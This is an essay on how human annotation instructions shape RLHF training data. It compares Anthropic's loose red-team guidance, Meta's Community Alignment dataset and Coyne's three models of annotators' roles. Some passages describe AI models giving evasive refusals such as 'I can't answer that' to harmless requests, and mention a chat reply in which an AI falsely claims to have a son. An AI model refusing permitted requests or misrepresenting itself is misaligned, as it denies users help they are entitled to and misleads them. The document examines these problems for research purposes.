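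$$L=\log(1+e^{-(c_1-c_2)})+\log(1+e^{-s_1c_1})+\log(1+e^{-s_2c_2})$$

Here answer 1 is the more harmful one, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual penalty for getting the order wrong. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

Suppose the model gives "the whole street laughs at her" a harm score of 4 and "tone-deaf" a score of 2. The first term is 0.13 and the total loss is 0.27. If it scores them −2 and −4 instead, the gap is the same, so the first term is still 0.13, but the total rises to 6.27 because the model has treated two unsafe answers as safe. Anthropic's labels gave training no such fixed boundary between safe and unsafe scores, because its red-team workers rated the success of whole conversations but never marked an individual reply as safe or unsafe.

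### Personal opinions from five countries

Researchers at Meta instead told people to apply only their own standards when they collected the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

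Community Alignment's instructions begin with the words "Personal Opinion Only" and tell people to disregard "what you think the company or others might value", as well as news articles and social media trends. Anthropic never gave its workers this much freedom. An Anthropic worker who chose the reply in which the AI said it had a son called Cody was breaking a rule, while a Community Alignment worker could choose it because they liked the story.

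The Meta researchers still checked the work. During training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests. In one, someone asks for a school science essay, and the four replies are an essay, a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers dropped anyone who failed two or more. Over the project, they removed more than 350 people for repeatedly failing checks of various kinds.

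This kind of test avoids the main objection to golden labels, that they can penalize workers for having different tastes from the researchers, because nobody who asks for an essay wants a joke about something else. Anthropic could have given its workers a few of these tests, separately from their own chats, without telling them what to like.

People also had to explain many of their choices, and auditors rated a sample of the explanations for quality. This check is riskier, since an auditor may find a reason unconvincing partly because they disagree with it. But the explanations, which Anthropic's labels lack, cover 44% of the comparisons and could help researchers work out why people chose one reply over another.

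For 2,582 requests, at least ten people judged the same set of replies. If nine choose a brisk answer and one chooses a warm one, that person may have made a mistake or may prefer warmth. A five-five split is much less likely to come from carelessness. Anthropic's data has one label per pair, so researchers can't use it to tell mistakes from differences in preference this way.

Zhang and colleagues found it hard to recruit a representative group, even with thousands of people. All the instructions were in English, which probably excluded many people outside the United States. Some people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Among the Indian participants, 69% were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance education as well.

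(They list Anthropic's dataset as the work of 115 people. This seems to be the number from the wider pool who answered Anthropic's survey, since the red-team project alone involved 324 people.)

### Free to choose, but between what?

Telling people to follow their own preferences achieves little if none of the replies matches those preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, the label can't record that a religious person wanted something else.

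The researchers surveyed 15,000 people and tested 21 language models. People within each country preferred widely different values, but the models' replies varied much less. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one reflected traditional values, such as religion and family ties, in only about 15% of cases. Asking for four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

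The variety of replies also affected training. In one experiment, an AI judge labelled three datasets as if it always preferred traditional values, and the researchers trained a small model on each. The model trained on replies that one model had written independently gave more traditional answers than the original model 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure was 56% with replies from 21 models and 81% with deliberately varied replies from one model.

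Anthropic's workers usually chose between two replies from the same model or from closely related ones, all derived from a model that followed Anthropic's own description of a good assistant. Workers could interpret "helpful" for themselves, but this freedom had less effect than it seems because Anthropic had already narrowed the range of replies they could choose from.

### Anthropic's change of instructions

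Later in 2022, Anthropic told the people testing its models to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. A rule like this can change a ranking considerably. Suppose a cautious model and a more helpful one compete in 100 red-team comparisons. In 60 of them, one reply is clearly more harmful, and the cautious model wins 50. In the other 40, both replies are harmless, but the cautious model says "I can't answer that" while the other explains its objections. If workers follow the rule, the more helpful model wins all 40, and the two models tie with 50 wins each.

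If workers choose at random in those 40, the cautious model wins 20 of them and 70 overall, a lead of about 147 Elo points. If they follow the new rule when comparing the same two models, the cautious one wins none of the 40 and 50 overall, so its lead disappears.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues think that penalising evasion raised the harmlessness score of their earlier model trained only to be helpful, and lowered the score of the one trained to be both helpful and harmless.

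But they applied the new rule only to these tests. They trained the older kind of model on labels collected when they had simply asked workers which reply was more harmful. In effect, they trained that model to satisfy one set of instructions and graded it by another, much as OpenAI had done with its priorities.

This matters for the paper's main result, that crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained with AI feedback on harm to one trained with human feedback. The AI feedback came from a model that read two replies and chose between them according to a written principle, such as choosing the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers wrote 16 of these principles and picked one at random for each comparison. They reworded some to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, but couldn't reword the question that the human workers had already answered.

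Part of the advantage may have come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model. A fairer comparison would have used new labels from workers who had also been told that evasion was undesirable.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also switched to AI comparisons for harm because they could then change a principle without paying for new labels, and because a short list of principles is much easier to understand than tens of thousands of human choices. They used 182,831 AI comparisons for harm but kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes a larger preference model that also used AI comparisons for harm and human comparisons for helpfulness.

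In Röttger and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had moved to prescriptive instructions for harm, which a model followed instead of a person. In a policy memo, Anthropic explains the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness more simply, saying that crowdworkers "often reward evasive responses to unethical requests". This is a little unfair to the red-team workers, who had chosen the more harmful reply, as Anthropic asked them to.

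### Extensions, witnesses or legislators

Choosing between prescriptive and descriptive instructions does not settle what a developer should do when it disagrees with a worker. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues that this depends on why the developer asked for the worker's judgment. Workers may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, giving evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of the public.

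| Role | Suitable workers | A question that fits | If the designers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply fits company policy? | They can overrule the worker |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, as far as you know? | They have a reason to change their minds |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | They have learned something about the public |
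| Authority | A representative group | Should the system be able to write this? | They have a reason to comply anyway |

Extension calls for prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions could suit either an opinion poll or a vote, and Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority separates the two. A company that polls people on whether its chatbot should swear can act against the results. If it has given those people authority over the decision, it has a reason to follow it even if it thinks they are wrong.

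Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers hired people who agreed with them, wrote the instructions themselves, and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. Coyne classifies Anthropic's collection as evidence because Anthropic defined its terms loosely, chose workers for their conversations rather than their agreement with anyone, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

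Coyne adds that the Slack channel weakened this evidence by mixing the researchers' views on hard cases with the workers', but accepts that Anthropic may have needed the channel to run the project. The linked instructions are arguably a bigger problem for this classification, since they described particular replies as good or bad.

It's also unclear what Anthropic's labels were supposed to be evidence of. Evidence about facts should come from people who know the subject or have time to look things up, and Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking. The select workers also weren't a representative group, as evidence about public opinion would require. Coyne suggests Anthropic wanted people good at thinking about complex questions. That fits how Anthropic hired them, though it never tested their judgment directly.

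### Whether vague instructions mix the roles

Coyne's most serious objection to current practice is that vague instructions leave workers to guess their role. Suppose a parent asks whether their nine-year-old can walk to school alone, and three workers prefer the more cautious reply. One remembers that Anthropic likes humility on sensitive questions. Another knows that the road to the school is dangerous. The third thinks an AI should never encourage parents to take risks. The first is extending Anthropic's judgment, the second is giving evidence and the third is setting a rule for how AIs should behave, but all three would give the same label.

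Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why workers so often disagree. This is plausible, but the experiments described above offer only limited support. The people who had a short definition of hate speech gave labels much like those of the group that Röttger and colleagues had asked for personal feelings, rather than splitting into those guessing at an official standard and those giving their own opinion. With little guidance, most people seem to choose the same role, even if their opinions differ.

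Detailed instructions don't reliably produce agreement on comparisons either. Coyne's example of fragmentation is OpenAI's request that contractors make sure replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but OpenAI also defined all three words at length. Those definitions don't fully answer the objection, since a contractor could still wonder whether to apply them as OpenAI would or as the public would. BeaverTails had 14 categories of harm, and its workers still agreed on only 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Many pairs are probably hard to rank, whatever role the worker has in mind.

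The objection is stronger when it concerns what anyone can learn from a label. If Anthropic's researchers saw that a worker preferred the cautious reply about walking to school, they couldn't tell whether the choice reflected a fact about roads, an opinion about parenting or their own instructions. Asking workers for a short explanation, as Meta did, would often make the reason clear.

Anthropic's data seems unlikely to mix all three roles, though. In the published pop-ups, Anthropic asked workers which reply was more helpful and honest, or more harmful, and didn't ask them to decide what AI systems should be allowed to do. Some workers may have thought about it that way anyway, but Anthropic hadn't chosen them to represent the public or promised to follow their decisions. The more realistic worry is that the data mixes workers' own judgments with their attempts to apply Anthropic's.

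### Who should set the standard

Bai and colleagues' first answer to complaints about loose instructions is that they were testing training techniques rather than defining good behaviour. That reasonably defends the experiment but doesn't explain why the instructions had to be loose. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a very similar technique with a much more detailed standard, and they also describe their aim as showing that the technique could align a model with a particular group of people for a particular purpose.

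A written standard makes some tests easier. If the instructions forbid invented prices, researchers can count the invented prices before and after training, rather than asking people again, as they must when the instructions only ask for the reply that people prefer. But Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could learn preferences that nobody had managed to write down, and a detailed rulebook would have made that harder to find out.

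Their second answer is that researchers shouldn't decide alone how deployed AI systems behave. In a passage that Coyne quotes, Bai and colleagues propose that "a larger set of societal stakeholders" could have a say in how developers create and curate this kind of data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues admit they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They also think that a wider group should redevelop the principles, which should vary with where and how people use the model.

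OpenAI's researchers similarly said they weren't claiming that they, their contractors or their customers were the right source of preferences. These are good reasons not to treat either dataset as a final standard, but they don't favour loose instructions over detailed ones. Loose instructions leave more of the decisions to the workers, and the around 30 freelancers Anthropic's researchers picked based on their conversations had no more right to decide for everyone than the researchers did.

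Coyne describes a later approach that fits the researchers' stated view better. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group that is representative or has some other claim to legitimacy picks the written principles, and a model applies them. Lovitt and Ganguli, who led the 2022 red-team paper, helped develop it. The public contributes where its views matter most, and nobody has to recruit a representative group to judge 100,000 pairs of replies.

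Coyne also warns that a developer can avoid blame by describing its workers as independent while keeping much of the control. A company could then blame a chatbot's bad advice on the crowd's preferences, even if the company's own instructions had encouraged it. Anthropic reduced this risk by publishing versions of its pop-ups and parts of its longer guidance, though not its Slack discussions.

Coyne proposes replacing one overall judgment with separate judgments from different groups. Developers could settle matters of style themselves, ask knowledgeable people about medical doses, survey the public about offensive language, and let a representative group decide how a model handles political controversies. A reply about compulsory vaccination might involve all four, but Anthropic's workers had to express their view of it by pressing a single button. Separate judgments would cost more to collect,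 and Coyne concedes that someone would still have to decide how much each should count.
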